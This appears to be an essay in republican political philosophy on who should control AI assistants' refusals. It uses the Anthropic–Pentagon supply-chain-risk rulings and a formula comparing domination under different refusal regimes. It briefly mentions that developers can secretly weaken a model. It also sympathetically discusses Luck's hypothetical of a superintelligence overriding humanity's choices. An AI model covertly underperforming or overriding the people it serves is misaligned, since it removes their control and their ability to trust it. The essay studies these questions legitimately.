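Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in two courts, under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called one version of the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon thought it had contracted for (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, replied that the law doesn't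 count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that sort of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

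The two sides made much the same complaint about each other. The department didn't want military operations to depend on a company that could change its software at will. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A republican can accept both complaints. Judge Lin saw no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. But developers can weaken a model secretly, and in June Anthropic briefly planned to do this to people developing AI.

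An elected government shouldn't automatically prevail over a company that nobody elected, since the public doesn't control a decision just because an official makes it. Congress could pass a law on how the armed forces may use AI, and voters would share control of that law. But a secretary who can end a company's limits by threatening its business is using his own discretion. The Americans whom Anthropic's surveillance ban was meant to protect have little say in how he uses it, and they had no say in the ban either.

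The department could fairly defend cancelling its own contract by saying that customers may stop buying. But the designation also keeps contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so the department is using its position to limit other companies' choices as well.

Anthropic could at least contest what happened to it. Two sets of judges considered its case, and it received written reasons and a dissent. In its petition, it complained that the secretary had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. When Claude refuses a request, the user is usually told but gets no hearing.

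Because of this kind of pressure, a company may not decide alone what its assistant refuses. A government that can punish the company already has some control over those refusals, without passing a law that voters could see and object to. It could also push for refusals, by asking developers to refuse its critics and calling this the protection of public institutions.

### Comparing the totals

Even if a refusal depends on someone's unchecked power, it may prevent more domination than it creates. Some republicans, including Lovett, think a society should minimize total domination. Simpson explains that the total depends on things like how important the affected choices are, how many parts of a person's life they cover, and how easily the powerful can interfere with them.

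*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) defends accepting some domination, in reply to Sparrow. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, decadent and frightened, decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts, and a friendly superintelligence steps in to stop it. The superintelligence dominates humanity, but Luck thinks this future is better than one in which it could never act against people's interests. He compares this to parenting, citing Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should raise children under the least dominating arrangement they can manage.

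Luck concludes that we shouldn't want to be completely free. A republican needn't accept that conclusion, because humanity in this story is about to dominate or destroy everybody else, and stopping it may well reduce the total amount of domination. The same reasoning supports refusing the mayor's aide, but it gives much less support to refusing the voter, who isn't threatening anyone.

The council comparison is awkward because one of the powers doesn't exist yet. The aide's override is only a possibility, which for Pettit matters in proportion to its likelihood, but the developer's power over its assistant is real now. Let *H* be the amount of domination the override would bring, *q* the amount by which the refusal reduces the chance of it, and *h* the extra domination that comes with the refusal policy. The refusal lowers the expected total if

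*q* × *H* > *h*.

If the override would be a thousand times worse than the policy, the refusal has to reduce the chance of an override by more than one in a thousand. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows why rival assistants matter. If the aide can easily get the same software elsewhere, *q* is close to zero and the refusal achieves almost nothing.

*h* is probably smaller than it first appears. A developer that never refuses anything could start refusing tomorrow, and republicans object to that power whether or not anyone uses it. Its users would get more help, but only because the developer allowed it. A refusal policy mostly adds equipment and habit, such as classifiers and staff to run them, which make the next refusal easier. Removing the power itself would require changing the law or releasing the model for people to run themselves.

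Pettit wants people's security to be equal as well as adequate, and he quotes Cicero's remark that liberty isn't liberty at all unless it is equal throughout. A policy that protected five thousand townspeople by leaving a handful of clerks with no way to appeal might therefore provide a great deal of security in total and still wrong the clerks.

| | Ballot case | Council case |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals | The voter gets her help. If a million others do the same, the developer gains sway over the election | The aide gets his software. If it works, one office dominates the whole town |
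| Refusals set by the company | The voter loses a convenience. The developer gains no sway over her vote, but could start choosing candidates whenever it liked | The aide has to look elsewhere. The town depends on the company's will, and on any government able to press the company |
| Refusals under public law, with appeal | The voter shares control of the rule and can challenge it, but politicians gain a say in how software handles elections | Every developer has to refuse, and the clerk can appeal. A later government could repeal the law |

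In the ballot case, the totals are all fairly small, and the ranking is uncertain. The company's refusal does the voter little harm and slightly limits the company's own influence. A law would give her a share of control, but legislators usually want to be re-elected, and some would be glad to regulate what an assistant may say about candidates. The safest law would probably be a narrow one that gave politicians little to abuse. It would make developers honour each voter's own setting and separately ban steering voters towards a candidate.

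The differences are much larger in the council case. Having no refusals is the worst arrangement unless the aide could easily get the software anyway. Refusals set by the company are better, and a public law is better still, because it binds the company's competitors, which the aide would try next, and gives the clerk a hearing. The law raises *q* and lowers *h* in the formula, but it won't stop an aide who can run a capable model on his own computers.

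The law works well against a mayor because the national government has authority over him. If the aide worked for a president instead, the officials enforcing the law might be the people it was meant to stop, and a developer's own refusal would be valuable because the government didn't control it. This is an argument for a mixed arrangement in which the law sets the refusals that every developer must have, developers can openly refuse governments more than the law requires, and courts can review both.

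That would leave developers with some discretion over what they do for officials. But Pettit is willing to assume that dominating a group matters only because of how it affects individuals. A developer that declines to build a surveillance system for a government department therefore dominates nobody, unless people depend on the work it has refused to do. If it refused to help the same government pay pensions, the pensioners would have a complaint.
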